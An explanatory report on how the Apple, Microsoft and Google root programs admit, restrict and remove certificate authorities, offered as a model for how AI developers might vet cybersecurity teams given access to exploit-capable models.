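# The closed root programs of Apple, Microsoft and Google as a model for vetting AI cyber defenders

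## What is a root program, and why does its list matter?

A root program is the team and rules a software company uses to decide which organisations its products will trust to vouch for websites. These organisations, called certificate authorities (CAs), issue the digital certificates that browsers use to check that they have reached the real website and not an impostor. The four root programs that matter most for the public web are run by Apple, Microsoft, Google and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Mozilla debates CAs' applications in an open forum. The other three make the final decision internally, though they differ in how much they do in public. Google, for instance, states in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) that it includes or removes CAs "as it deems appropriate at its sole discretion".

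### How a browser checks a website

To set up a secure connection to an online shop, a browser needs the shop's public key, a long number that lets it confirm that the other end holds the matching secret key. An attacker who controls the network could send a different key and read everything that follows. The shop's server therefore sends a certificate, a document that ties the shop's domain name to its public key and carries the digital signature of a certificate authority (CA). Before signing, the CA has to verify that the applicant controls the domain. Google's *How Chrome Root Program keeps users safe* (2023) describes one method, in which the CA picks a random value, has the applicant place it on the website, and then looks for it there.

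The browser still has to check the CA's signature, and for that it needs the CA's public key. This key usually arrives in a second certificate, the intermediate, which the CA uses for day-to-day issuance. The CA signs the intermediate with the key of its root certificate. The root signs itself, but anyone can make a certificate that does that, so the browser relies on a list of trusted certificates already held by the device or browser, called the root store. *Certificate Root Stores* (Purushothaman, Thompson and Abdou, 2022) explains that a browser accepts a chain of any length only if it leads to a certificate on that list.

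Chrome also checks the certificate's dates, the strength of its keys and whether the chain passes through a CA that Google has blocked. Even if a certificate passes these checks, Chrome won't trust it unless the root at the end of its chain is in the store.

### Why one bad CA endangers every site

This procedure does not tie a website to the CA it chose. A browser that trusts two hundred roots will accept a certificate for a bank from any of them, including those the bank has never dealt with. So the bank cannot protect its customers by buying from a careful CA, because an attacker will look for a careless one. According to *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026), there are hundreds of root CAs and each is a single point of failure. Google likewise says that every CA it adds to its own list gives attackers one more target. It cites a 2011 case in which a compromised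 CA led to a large-scale attack on web users in Iran.

The first qualification is that some CAs face limits on the names they may vouch for. Microsoft's contracts with government CAs, for example, confine them to government domains, although Purushothaman and colleagues could not establish that any technical check enforces this. The second is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs in which CAs record the certificates they issue, so that outsiders can search for ones that should not exist. When Chrome connects to a site, it checks for evidence that the certificate was logged. This makes a false certificate much harder to hide than it was in 2011. But a CA can still issue one, and someone still has to notice the log entry and act on it. The organization able to act is very often a root program.

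### Shared rules, separate lists

The programs do not start from nothing each time they judge a CA. They share three things.

The Baseline Requirements are the minimum rules for issuing website certificates. CAs and browser makers agree on them in an industry body, the CA/Browser Forum, whose members include Apple, Microsoft, Google and Mozilla. The rules specify, for example, how a CA must check that an applicant controls a domain. Each root program can add its own requirements.

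Outside audits are the main evidence that a CA follows the rules. An accredited auditor, often a large accounting firm such as EY or PwC, examines the CA against either WebTrust, a set of criteria from the accounting profession, or the standards of ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body. The CA pays for the audit, and the root programs read the result.

The Common CA Database (CCADB) holds much of this information. Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy Archive* describes it as a Mozilla-run datastore that browser makers, operating system makers and CAs use to share details of the ownership, operating history and audit history of CA certificates.

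The programs have much in common, but their lists differed widely when Purushothaman and colleagues compared them in 2022. Microsoft's store held 432 root certificates, Apple's 159 and Mozilla's 158. Of the 503 distinct certificates across the three stores, only 123 appeared in all three. Government roots explained part of the gap, as Microsoft trusted 61 of them, Apple 11 and Mozilla 9. These totals include roots trusted for email or software as well as websites, so they overstate how many CAs could impersonate a shop. More recently, Unmitigated Risk's *Introducing the WebPKI Observatory* put Microsoft's store at 346 trusted roots, still the largest. Wilson (2026), in *Mozilla News*, reported 70 Mozilla roots trusted for both websites and email, which are only part of its store.

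### Who relies on which list

A program's power depends on how much software uses its list, and browser market share is a decent first measure. TechnologyChecker's *Chrome Market Share Q3 2026* (2026) reports figures from Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for a large part of the web. Between July and September 2026, Chrome made 68.60% of the web requests that Cloudflare attributed to humans, Safari 17.77%, Microsoft's Edge 6.93% and Firefox 3.65%.

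Other trackers count differently, but their figures are of the same order of magnitude. StatCounter, which counts page views on sites that carry its tag, put Chrome at 66.36% and Firefox at 2.8% in September, according to TechnologyChecker's *Firefox Market Share Q3 2026* (2026). Firefox does better on desktop computers, where its share was 5.64% in November, according to *Latest desktop browser stats suggest Firefox is losing steam* (Cubbins, 2026).

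Chrome on iPhones uses Apple's root store and Apple's code for checking certificates, because Apple's policies prevent it from using Google's list. Microsoft reports the same restriction for Edge on iPhones and iPads. The market share figures need correcting for this before they can show how widely each root store is used, since Cloudflare's *Browser Market Share Report for 2025 Q4* counts Chrome on iOS, the iPhone's operating system, as Chrome.

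iOS produced 19.34% of human requests in the third quarter, and Chrome's share within iOS was about 25.1% in mid-2026. Multiplying the two gives an estimate of a little under 5% of human requests for Chrome on iOS, which uses Apple's root store rather than Google's. Opera's *WebPKI & Trust Anchors* states that the Opera browser, with 1.23% of requests, accepts chains that end in Google's store. The table below counts the Chrome requests on iOS under Apple and the Opera requests under Google.

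| Root store | Main software that relies on it | Approximate share of human web requests, Q3 2026 | Root certificates in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Chrome Root Store) | Chrome on Windows, macOS, ChromeOS, Linux and Android; Opera | 65% | Launched after the count |
| Apple | macOS and iOS; Safari; Chrome and Edge on iPhones | 23% | 159 |
| Microsoft | Windows; Edge on Windows and macOS | 7% | 432 |
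| Mozilla | Firefox; the Thunderbird email program | under 4% | 158 |

Browser traffic probably understates the reach of the last two. Email programs and other applications also check certificates, and many use the operating system's list, which on Windows is Microsoft's. Mozilla's influence extends beyond Firefox because Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, and Google's Android derive their system lists from Mozilla's. Purushothaman and colleagues found that a CA had to be in Mozilla's store before it could apply to join either system's list.

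On a single Mac, Safari, Chrome, Edge and Firefox use four different lists, so the same website can open in one browser and fail in another, though hardly any users know this.

### How Google came to keep its own list

There are now four big lists for browsers, but until recently there were three, because Chrome used the list of whatever operating system it ran on. Microsoft decided which CAs Chrome trusted on Windows, and Apple decided on the Mac.

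Google told CAs of its plan to change this at a CA/Browser Forum meeting in October 2020, and the first version of its policy dates from that December. The policy set up a transitional store, which Google filled mainly with CAs whose certificates already worked in Chrome on most systems. A revised policy followed in June 2022, and Google announced the launch of the Chrome Root Program on the Chromium Blog on 19 September 2022. *Chrome Browser Update* (2022), Google's slides from that October, described the program as "open for business". The new store began reaching users with Chrome 105 on Windows and macOS, and became the default on both with Chrome 108. ChromeOS and Linux followed with Chrome 114, and Android with Chrome 115.

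Google's main stated reason for keeping its own list was consistency. In its launch post, Google argued that one list and one method of checking would give users and developers the same results on every system. Google gave a more technical reason in a message to Mozilla's public mailing list in late 2020. A root store works together with the code that checks certificates, and Apple and Microsoft both use their own code to limit particular CAs. Chrome was replacing the operating system's code with its own, so if it had borrowed only the list, it would not have enforced those limits. Mozilla had long given similar reasons for keeping its own store.

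Observers also saw an advantage in speed. Press reports from the time, collected in Jennings's *Who you gonna trust?*, noted that Chrome's security team could ban a misbehaving CA sooner than if it had to wait for an operating system maker. Readers' comments in the same round-up were mostly hostile. One complained that every CA would now have to get into yet another store, and another asked how long it would be before Google started revoking trust in its competitors. A third pointed out that Chrome would no longer agree with other software on the user's computer. This is a fair reply to the argument from consistency, because the change that made Chrome consistent across platforms, except on the iPhone, also made it less consistent with other software on the same device.

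The suspicion about competitors is harder to assess from the founding documents. Chrome's 2020 message praised Mozilla's program as the "gold standard" and promised to keep discussion of CAs on Mozilla's list, but it also said that Chrome's leadership would settle any conflict. The arrangement therefore combined public evidence with private decisions from the start.

### What a refusal does to a CA

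A small furniture shop might buy a certificate from a CA whose root is in Apple's, Microsoft's and Mozilla's stores but not in Google's. After the owner installs it, the site loads on an iPhone in both Safari and Chrome, because both browsers use Apple's list there. It also loads for customers using Edge or Firefox on a laptop.

A customer who opens the same address in Chrome on Android, Windows or a Mac gets a warning page instead of the shop. If the shop's visitors resemble the web as a whole, nearly two thirds of their requests will trigger that warning. The proportion depends on the country, since Chrome's share of traffic in June 2026 ranged from 50.9% in Germany to 89.0% in India. Some customers may click past the warning, but a shop that asks for card details can hardly count on that.

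The certificate is technically sound and the CA may have passed every audit, but neither helps the owner, who will buy from a CA that all four programs accept. Switching is easy because software can now request and install certificates automatically.

A refusal by another program would have the same result. If Apple's store lacked the root, the shop would lose roughly a quarter of its traffic, including nearly all visits from iPhones. The shop would have little reason to accept even the loss of Mozilla's few per cent when a rival CA sells the same product without the gap. A public CA therefore needs to be on all four lists, which gives each program something close to a veto over its business.

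Market evidence is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. Purushothaman and colleagues examined about 585,000 trusted website and other end-user certificates in 2022 and found that almost all of them worked with Apple's, Microsoft's and Mozilla's stores, while only 27 worked with just one. They attribute this to the small number of CAs that issue most certificates. That explanation is compatible with the veto, because customers have good reason to choose CAs that no program has refused.

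Sometimes only some programs accept a root. In a change log for January 2026, Bitsight, a company that rates organisations' security, listed a new root from the Chinese CA TrustAsia as present only in Chrome's and Mozilla's stores. An established CA can manage for a while by issuing from an older root that every program accepts. A newcomer has no older root, but it can ask an accepted CA to sign an intermediate for it. The programs monitor these arrangements too. The Mozilla report of March 2026 includes an approval for one with the Japanese domain registry JPRS.

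A refused CA can still operate by doing private work inside organisations, because companies can install any root they like on their own machines, and Chrome and Edge will accept it. The United States government is in roughly this position. Its federal root is in none of the four stores, according to the government's page *Trust stores*, so visitors to a public website that relied on it would see warnings if their devices lacked the root.

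A few AI developers have begun to keep similar lists. Their models are very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and the developers decide privately which security teams count as defenders and may use those models early or with fewer restrictions. As with CAs, admitting the wrong organisation can put outsiders at risk, and wrongly refusing a competent one can keep it from doing its work. But an AI developer's veto may be weaker than a root program's, because a CA needs every major root program to accept it, while a security team that one developer turns away can still apply to another.

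## How does a certificate authority get into each list?

A CA must apply to each root program separately. Google describes its process in the most detail and opens one stage of it to the public. Apple publishes its policy and release dates but has explained less about how it judges applications. Microsoft describes a full application process, but as of March 2026 it was not accepting new organisations.

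The programs are fairly open about their technical requirements. They are much less open about how they judge a CA that has met them.

### Google's seven steps

Google's *Apply for Inclusion* (2025) gives the route into Chrome's list as follows:

1. The CA gets access to the CCADB, the database that the programs share.
2. It enters its root certificate and fills in a record of its ownership, audits, policy documents and test websites.
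3. It submits a "Root Inclusion Request".
4. Google checks that the record is complete and meets the minimum requirements.
5. Anyone who wishes to comment does so in a CCADB public discussion.
6. Google reviews the application in detail, including whatever came out of the discussion.
7. Google makes its decision and tells the CA.

The discussion is the only public step and the only one with a fixed length, which is six weeks. *Updates to the CCADB Root Inclusion Public Discussion Process* (Wilson, 2026) describes a new public report that accompanies each application. The report shows which programs the CA has applied to, what value it claims to offer each of them, and the results of its latest audits. The announcement also links to the CA's full history of reported incidents.

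Aaron Gable, who works for the non-profit CA Let's Encrypt, asked whether these reports would still help someone who wondered, twenty years later, why their browser trusted a particular root. Wilson replied that the online reports would probably change, and agreed to attach a fixed copy to each announcement. The copy will show the application as it stood when the discussion opened, but not why Google accepted or rejected it, because Google decides afterwards and sends its answer to the CA.

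Ryan Dickson of Google's Chrome team told CAs in October 2025 that about 75% of submissions were incomplete or did not meet the policy at the initial check, according to the CA/Browser Forum's *2025-10-15 Minutes of the Forum* (2025). He said the team tries to point out problems early, and that applicants can email at any time to ask about their case. Google does not offer coaching beyond its published guidance.

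Google normally processes applications in the order they arrive, with some exceptions, but it doesn't promise how long this will take. It adds approved roots in its roughly quarterly updates, but doesn't guarantee that timing either.

A slow application may also have to meet rules that did not exist when the CA submitted it. Under the *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026), Google returns every request still under review to the applicant when it updates the policy, changing the request's status from "Verification By Root Store" to "CA Providing Data". The CA must check that it meets the new rules before it resubmits. Under Google's instructions from May 2025, it was up to the CA to ask for this status change if its request no longer met the rules.

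This could happen to the same applicant more than once. Google aims for roughly one policy update a year, but it published versions 1.6, 1.7 and 1.8 between February 2025 and February 2026. Resubmitting may not take much new work, because some updates are minor. Version 1.7, for example, mostly removed duplicated requirements.

CAs already in the store get more warning of changes. Google sent them a first draft of version 1.8 in October 2025 and a second in December. More than 20 CAs sent about 80 questions, and Google changed parts of the draft in response, according to the CA/Browser Forum's *2026-03-11 Minutes of the Forum F2F Meeting 67* (2026). Google had also previewed the changes at a Forum meeting, so outsiders could learn of them, but it ran the consultation for existing members.

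### What Google tests

Most of Google's requirements are specific enough for a CA to check before it applies.

The root's keys must be less than five years old when the CA applies. The CA must submit written evidence of when it generated the keys, along with a report from a qualified auditor. Google also plans to remove any root whose keys are more than 15 years old, so a root that enters with five-year-old keys can stay for about ten years.

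The root and everything below it must be used only to identify websites. A CA that also issues certificates for email or software needs separate roots for those. Google's reason is that Chrome uses its list only for websites. Google's policy already included this rule and the one on key age by January 2023.

An applicant's customers must be able to obtain and renew every type of website certificate automatically. To prove this works, the applicant runs public test websites and renews their certificates at least once every 30 days. Existing members have until March 2027 to meet similar requirements.

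The applicant must complete at least one full audit before it applies, and Google recommends that this first audit cover at least 180 days. Google lists both WebTrust and ETSI as audit schemes but accepts ETSI audits "on a discretionary basis", so even the audit requirement leaves Google some room for judgement. The applicant must also describe its practices accurately in a single policy document.

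### Value must exceed risk

A CA can meet all these requirements and still be rejected. Google accepts a CA only if it clearly shows that its value to the security and privacy of Chrome's users exceeds the risk of including it. Google rejects any CA that does not offer a broad service to all browser users.

Because one bad CA can endanger every site, Google refuses applicants by default. It expects them to make the case for admission, and showing that they are harmless is not enough.

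Google measures part of the value of a CA already in the store by looking at whether the CA is issuing certificates, whether websites use them, and whether Chrome relies on them when people browse. A new CA has no such record and can't easily build one while Chrome rejects its certificates.

Dean Coclin of the CA DigiCert asked at the October 2025 meeting how Google judges a CA with no history. Dickson answered that Google relies partly on applicants' forms and the documents describing their practices. It also looks for behaviour it has publicly listed as desirable, including the goals in its long-term plan, *Moving Forward, Together*. A newcomer can therefore improve its chances by adopting practices that Google has not yet made compulsory. But Google is judging what the CA plans to do, and two careful reviewers could easily disagree about how much a plan should count.

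Google gives examples of behaviour that demonstrates value and of reasons for rejection. It says that demonstrating value in these ways does not guarantee acceptance, that it may reject a CA on other grounds, and that it "is not obligated to justify any inclusion decision".

How much that clause matters depends on why the CA failed. If its keys are six years old, it can find the problem in the published policy and generate new ones. If Google thinks the CA would add too little value, the CA can't learn from the policy what to change, and Google need not tell it. What happens after a rejection also depends on the reason, and Google again has sole discretion over it.

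Dickson's account suggests that Google tells applicants more than it has to, at least about incomplete submissions, but applicants have no right to the extra information.

### Apple's two release windows

Apple has retired its old root program policy page. The authoritative version is now on GitHub, a website for sharing and tracking changes to code and documents.

Apple usually adds approved roots to its operating systems twice a year. It makes final decisions by the end of January for the spring release, which generally reaches users around March, and by the end of June for the autumn release, which reaches them around September (Apple, 2026).

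These dates apply only to releasing roots and set no deadline for reviewing an application. Dustin Hollenback, who leads Apple's program, explained at the March 2026 Forum meeting that the review comes first, can take a long time and may end in rejection. After approving a root, Apple still has considerable work to do before releasing it. Hollenback mentioned a root that would probably be approved but had narrowly missed a window and would have to wait for the next one. A root that misses the January deadline by a day would reach users around September instead of March.

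Hollenback also listed "positive signals" that Apple looks for, two of which apply to every applicant. Apple wants a CA to show that it intends to limit its number of roots, and it wants policy documents whose wording measurably meets the requirements. Hollenback complained that many CAs state in these documents that they comply with the Baseline Requirements, without explaining how.

Apple also looks favourably on a CA that volunteers to replace its multi-purpose roots with single-purpose ones. Only CAs that Apple already trusts can earn this credit, since a newcomer has no old roots to replace. Newcomers may not need it, because Apple's draft policy would require every new root to have a single purpose.

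These signals help applicants, but they are much less specific than Google's tests. Hollenback said that Apple could describe its criteria and expectations more fully in a future document, as other programs do. Apple was working on the process as well. In October 2025, Wilson and Hollenback (2025), in *Apple Root Program*, named the review of inclusion requests as a priority, along with improvements to how Apple handles them internally. (This is Clint Wilson, Hollenback's predecessor at Apple, and not Ben Wilson of Mozilla.)

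### What Apple asks a CA

Apple's list of questions for CAs is a better guide to what it wants. IdenTrust (2025), an American CA with over 25 years in the business, published its answers in a six-page statement. The statement is labelled "Commercial in Confidence", but anyone can read it because Apple asks for a link to an externally hosted document.

Apple first asks what value and benefits the CA provides to Apple. It then asks how the CA reports incidents, maintains its audits and policies, and contributes to the CA/Browser Forum. It also asks about automation and about how the CA replaces old roots, checks certificates for errors, and notifies customers before changes.

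Some of IdenTrust's answers contain claims that outsiders can check. It commits to disclosing an incident within 72 hours and publishing a full report within 14 days. It runs automatic checks on every certificate before and after issuing it, and blocks the certificate if the first check finds a problem. It also admits that, although it can issue certificates through ACME, the standard protocol for automated issuance, it does not yet support ACME's method of checking who controls a domain.

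Other questions tend to draw assurances more than evidence. Apple asks whether the CA's future goals match those of the CA community, and IdenTrust answers yes. Apple also asks how the CA aligns with its policy on privacy, and IdenTrust replies that it collects only the personal data it needs to issue certificates. A serious applicant is unlikely to answer either question badly. The statement shows which subjects Apple cares about, but not how Apple weighs the answers or which ones could lead it to reject an application.

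Apple also checks whether a CA has good reason to add roots. IdenTrust has two multipurpose roots and is seeking trust for nine new single-purpose ones. Two of the new roots are for websites, and the rest are for email, software, timestamps and identifying users or devices. Most come in pairs because IdenTrust wants one root for each of two families of cryptography.

Only the two website roots could qualify for Chrome's list. From September 2027, Google will allow each CA at most two roots, not counting those being phased out. Apple has set no fixed limit. Hollenback said that replacing one root that serves five purposes with five single-purpose roots would be reasonable, but that Apple would question three website roots that appeared to do the same job. IdenTrust's nine roots fall between these examples, so Apple will have to decide whether the pairs are justified.

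Some of the evidence that Apple can use is private. Its draft policy would require a CA to have a Detailed Controls Report, a fuller account of what the CA's auditors examined, and to give it to Apple within 30 days of a request. The report would give Apple's reviewers a better view of the CA, but Apple does not intend it for publication, so outsiders could not fully check the resulting decision.

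### Microsoft's closed door

Microsoft has suspended applications from new CAs and posted a notice telling them to check back later, with no reason or reopening date. Karina Goodley of Microsoft confirmed the suspension at the October 2025 Forum meeting, and the notice was still up in March 2026.

Existing members can still add roots. Goodley told the March meeting that Microsoft treats a new root from a company it already trusts as a replacement request. The suspension therefore protects established CAs from new competition, whatever its purpose. A newcomer could satisfy Google, Apple and Mozilla, and Windows and Edge would still reject its root.

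When applications are open, a CA emails a form to Microsoft and joins a queue. Once its turn comes, Microsoft checks whether it meets the requirements and judges whether admitting it would benefit Microsoft's customers. This benefit test resembles Google's value test, though Microsoft says less about what counts as a benefit.

Microsoft also investigates a CA's management, operations and ultimate ownership, including whether a state owns it. These checks make sense because a CA with good technical controls could still answer to someone with a reason to misuse it. But Microsoft does not say which owners or state links would rule a CA out.

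If the application looks promising, Microsoft may give preliminary approval and set a deadline for the remaining work. The CA can wait until then to commission its audits. This is easier on a newcomer than Google's process, which requires the CA to complete a full audit before it can apply.

Microsoft also lets commercial CAs that have been issuing certificates for less than 90 days start with an audit of their readiness at a single point in time. They must have another audit within 90 days of issuing their first certificate, and one every year after that.

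If a government CA passes a standard WebTrust or ETSI audit, Microsoft treats it like a commercial CA and does not limit the certificates it issues. The CA can instead use an equivalent audit under its own country's rules, but it must then accept restrictions, including issuing website certificates only for government-controlled domains. The contractual limits on government CAs mentioned earlier therefore do not apply to every government-run CA.

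The CA must also justify each purpose for which it wants Microsoft to trust its root. Microsoft's *Program Requirements* allow the CA to cite either certificates it already issues for that purpose or a business plan to start issuing them within a year of the root's release.

Every CA must sign a contract as the last step before joining. Microsoft charges no fee, but members take on obligations. For example, if Microsoft decides that a certificate conflicts with the aims of its program, it can ask the CA to revoke it. The CA has 24 hours to comply or request an exception, which Microsoft grants or denies at its sole discretion.

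Microsoft also reserves the right to reject a CA "for any reason or no reason at all", and it notifies applicants by email if they don't get preliminary approval. This gives it more discretion than Google, which publicly commits to weighing value against risk, though Google need not explain the result.

Once Microsoft has approved a root, the CA may not have to wait long for it to be added to the list. Microsoft updates its list nine times a year, in every month except January, July and December, while Apple updates its list twice a year.

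Microsoft is also changing its standards for new roots. In *Microsoft Face to Face 67 Presentation*, Goodley (2026) proposed that from July 2026 new roots should last no more than ten years, down from a maximum of 25. CAs would also need separate roots for websites, email and software. While the suspension lasts, these rules affect only existing members.

The programs' requirements differ. Goodley's proposal would still allow a root to be used both for websites and for identifying users to a server, whereas Google accepts a new root only if it is dedicated to websites. At the March meeting, Roman Fischer of the Swiss CA SwissSign asked the programs to coordinate their requirements for policy documents, which CAs find increasingly hard to reconcile. Hollenback replied that the programs do so where possible, but that each has its own goals.

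### Getting in through another CA

A newcomer may hope to avoid the wait by getting an accepted CA to sign an intermediate certificate for it. The root programs have good reason to watch these deals, because otherwise an accepted CA could choose new members for them.

Google requires at least three weeks' notice and its express approval before a member signs such a certificate. A case from 2026 shows that CAs can break this rule unintentionally. SECOM, a Japanese CA, signed a certificate for its newer root with an old root that Chrome trusted. The domain registry JPRS already ran intermediates beneath the newer root, so Chrome began to trust those as well.

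According to SECOM's incident report on Bugzilla, the public tracker where CAs report their mistakes, Google told the company in August that it had breached version 1.8 of the policy by bringing JPRS's intermediates into Chrome's store without authorisation. SECOM explained that it had understood the approval rule but had failed to apply it to this situation.

Apple also plans to require approval, and would require it for each new certificate even if it had approved the same outside operator before. Dimitris Zacharopoulos of the Greek CA HARICA asked whether Apple would decide within a set time, such as 30 or 60 days. Hollenback would not commit to a deadline, so a CA would not know when to expect an answer, as with an ordinary application.

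Buying an accepted CA is not a reliable way onto a list either. Google wants at least 30 days' notice of a sale, warns CAs not to assume that trust passes to the buyer, and may make the CA apply again. Microsoft requires 120 days' notice before a root is transferred to a new owner.

### How many applicants succeed?

None of the three companies appears to publish regular figures for applications received, accepted, refused or pending. The best available number is from October 2025, when Dickson put Google's queue at "around 4". Apple has mentioned individual cases but no total.

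Dickson's figure of 75% covers incomplete or deficient submissions, not refusals. Some of the CAs that submitted them may have corrected their applications and got in later. The number of CAs that met the basic requirements but failed Google's value test would be better evidence of how Google uses its discretion, but Google has not released it.

Mozilla discloses more. Wilson reported 30 inclusion requests in March 2026. Ten applicants were still providing information, and Mozilla was verifying information from another 15. Three were ready for discussion or a review of their policy documents, one was under public discussion, and one had recently won approval. The public can also follow each application on Bugzilla, according to Mozilla's *CA/Root Inclusion Overview*.

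Google's queue looks much shorter than Mozilla's, but the figures may not be comparable. Mozilla's total includes applicants that have not finished their paperwork, and Dickson did not say whether Google's does.

### The three routes compared

Apple's entries in the table reflect its March 2026 presentation. Microsoft's entries describe its normal process, which was closed to new CAs that month.

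| | Google | Apple | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Detailed tests of keys, purpose, automation and audits; value must exceed risk | Policy on GitHub; a short list of positive signals | Technical and audit rules; checks on ownership and state links; benefit to customers |
| Public stage | Six-week CCADB discussion | None mentioned; the CCADB's public report can include the CA's answers to Apple | None in the published steps |
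| Deadline for the program | None | None for the review; release decisions by the end of January or June | None |
| Reasons owed to the applicant | None | No commitment mentioned | None |
| Route after refusal | At Google's discretion, depending on the reason | None mentioned | None described |

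## How does each program remove a certificate authority?

Apple, Microsoft and Google can each remove a CA gradually or all at once. To remove it gradually, they set a cut-off date, and their software rejects certificates issued after that date but accepts older ones until they expire. Blocking or fully removing the CA stops all the CA's certificates from working as soon as the change reaches a device.

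A cut-off date gives websites time to buy certificates from another CA, but it is much harsher for the CA, which can no longer sell certificates that work for that program's users.

### Chrome's cut-off date

Google's mildest measure is to restrict a root to certain domains, such as those of one country. Under the *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.6* (2025), Google can add this limit to its own list, so the CA does not have to issue a new root.

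The next step up is a cut-off date, which Google calls SCTNotAfter. An SCT, or "signed certificate timestamp", is the signed record of the time that a Certificate Transparency log returns when a CA submits a certificate. Under Google's *CT Policy*, a publicly trusted certificate needs a sufficient set of these timestamps to work in Chrome. To impose a cut-off, Google attaches a date to the root, and Chrome rejects certificates under that root whose timestamps are later.

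Every certificate also states when its validity begins, but the CA writes that date and could falsify it. When Microsoft (2017) acted against the Chinese CAs WoSign and StartCom, it listed back-dating certificates first among their bad practices. A timestamp from an outside log is much harder for a CA to falsify.

Google removes the root from its list once no website certificates from before the cut-off are still valid, so the removal should not affect any working website.

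### One certificate before the date and one after

Suppose Google sets a cut-off at the end of 30 September for Alder Trust, an invented CA. Alder issues a 90-day certificate to a furniture shop on 29 September and another to a bakery on 1 October. The certificates are otherwise alike, and Alder checked both domains correctly.

The shop's certificate has a log timestamp from before the cut-off, so it works in Chrome until it expires on 28 December. The owner may notice nothing until renewal, when a new certificate from Alder would fail.

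The bakery's certificate fails immediately, and visitors using Chrome on Android, Windows or a Mac see a warning page. Alder can't fix this by backdating the certificate to 29 September, because the log's timestamp still shows 1 October. It can't skip the log either, because Chrome would reject a certificate without timestamps. Visitors using Chrome on an iPhone can still open the site unless Apple has acted too.

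Now suppose Google removes Alder's root completely on 1 November. The shop's certificate stops working as soon as a visitor's copy of Chrome receives the new list, although it had 57 days left. The bakery's certificate continues to fail.

Full removal therefore harms the shop even though the CA was in good standing when the shop bought its certificate. But with a cut-off date, any false certificates that Alder issued earlier would keep working too. If an attacker had already used such certificates to impersonate a bank, Google would need to block them individually or remove the root.

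### Blocking and full removal in Chrome

Google can block a single certificate, or everything that depends on a particular public key, through the CRLSet, a list that Chrome downloads in the background without needing a browser update. If someone stole the key of one intermediate, Google could block that key without affecting the CA's other intermediates.

Full removal takes the root itself off the list, so Chrome no longer trusts it unless an organisation has installed it on its own machines.

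Google does not explain in its policy when it would choose one measure over another. It says it is prepared to use "a variety of mechanisms" as necessary. In its rules on replacing old roots, Google also acknowledges that some versions of Chrome cannot receive updates to the list. Removing a root from the current list would presumably not affect those versions.

### Microsoft's five measures

Microsoft has more measures than Google because Windows uses its list to check software as well as websites. A developer can sign a program with a certificate from a CA, and Windows checks the signature to see who made the program and whether anyone has altered it. A separate service often adds a timestamp to the signature to show that the developer signed the program while the certificate was valid.

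A website can replace its certificate in minutes, but a developer can't easily re-sign programs that are already on millions of computers. Microsoft therefore needs a way to distrust a CA without invalidating all its customers' old software. The table below gives Microsoft's definitions of its measures, roughly from mildest to harshest.

| Measure | Effect on website certificates | Effect on signed software |
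|---|---|---|
| NotBefore | Certificates issued after the date fail; older ones keep working | Signatures with a timestamp from before the date stay valid |
| Removing one purpose | All fail if Microsoft removes the website purpose | All signatures fail if Microsoft removes the software purpose, even those with a timestamp |
| Disable | All fail | Signatures with a timestamp from before the date stay valid |
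| Remove | All fail | All fail |
| Disallow | All fail, and users cannot restore trust | All fail, and users cannot restore trust |

The name "NotBefore" is confusing because the measure affects certificates issued after the chosen date. The name matches that of the certificate field for the start of validity. If Windows relies on that field, a dishonest CA could get around the cut-off by back-dating certificates. Microsoft nevertheless used NotBefore against WoSign and StartCom, the two CAs it had accused of back-dating.

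Disable differs from NotBefore mainly in its effect on websites. If Microsoft disabled Alder's root on 1 November, the furniture shop's certificate would fail in Edge on Windows, but a program signed and timestamped in September would still pass the check. If Microsoft removed the root instead, the program would fail too.

After a removal, users can still install the root by hand. Disallow prevents this by putting the certificate on a separate list of untrusted certificates, which Windows also downloads. In slides for the CA/Browser Forum, Microsoft described Disallow as "designed for major security incidents". Disallow can also block a single website's certificate or an intermediate.

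Microsoft introduced disable and NotBefore in successive updates to Windows 10. Under its older rules, Microsoft (2015) warned CAs that it would remove roots regardless of any unexpired certificates beneath them. The newer measures disrupt fewer customers, but Microsoft said in a 2020 release note that they would not affect versions of Windows before Windows 10.

### How Apple's changes reach a device

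Apple also uses cut-off dates, which it calls effective dates. Apple's *Changes to Certification Authorities and certificates* lists 15 roots from five CAs with effective dates in June or November 2024. Ten of the roots belong to Entrust, a large CA. Apple expects certificates issued on or before the effective date to work until they expire. It limits each change to particular purposes, such as websites, email or timestamps.

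Apple calls all this "removing" CAs or certificates from its root stores, even though older certificates still work. An announcement that Apple has removed a CA may therefore mean only that Apple has set a cut-off date.

Apple also has stronger measures. It distinguishes removed certificates from blocked ones in the notes to its *security certificates* source code. Removed certificates have expired or become outdated, and Apple devices no longer trust them. Blocked certificates always cause a failure that the user can't override. An Apple support page from the iOS 17 period also described an intermediate category, "Always Ask", in which the device let the user decide.

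Apple usually delivers these changes in a system update, because the root store comes preinstalled with its operating systems, which all share the same list. Apple says that its devices can also update certificates separately over the network if a preinstalled root becomes compromised, although an organisation that manages its employees' devices can turn this feature off.

The version numbers of Apple's lists suggest that it has used the second route. According to *Certificate Trust Store on iPhone, iPad, Mac*, a guide on Apple's user forum, a list whose number ends in 00 came with a system release, and a list with any other ending was a standalone update. By that rule, list 2024051501, which iOS 18.3.2 used, was a standalone update from May 2024.

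It is less clear which route Apple uses to send the cut-off dates. Apple released iOS 18.3.2 in March 2025, after all the dates above had passed, but the list in that release was from May 2024. Apple may have sent the dates separately or added them to the list in advance.

Older devices can miss changes altogether. A user reported in *Apple’s Certificate-Extension Updates Continue for Older Operating Systems* that an iPad running iPadOS 17.7.10 still used a list from April 2024, which included three expired certificates. Apple's statement about its effective dates covers only "up-to-date Apple systems", so a certificate that fails on a new iPhone might still work on an old iPad.

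### Breaches and security incidents

The most serious reason for removing a CA is that it has broken the rules or lost control of its systems. WoSign and StartCom back-dated certificates, issued some they should not have, revoked others by accident and reused serial numbers that should have been unique. Microsoft responded with a cut-off date, which it called "natural deprecation".

Google treats any failure to meet its policy as an incident, along with any other situation that may affect a CA's integrity, trustworthiness or compatibility. The CA must report every incident publicly on Bugzilla, however small its effect. If it misses a required deadline for revoking the affected certificates, it must file a second report.

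Google says that it considers each incident case by case. In version 1.6 of its policy, Google named four factors that matter, without limiting itself to them:

- whether the CA shows that it understands the root causes
- whether it commits to changes that clearly address those causes, with a timetable
- how it has handled past incidents and whether it kept its promises
- how severely the incident affected security

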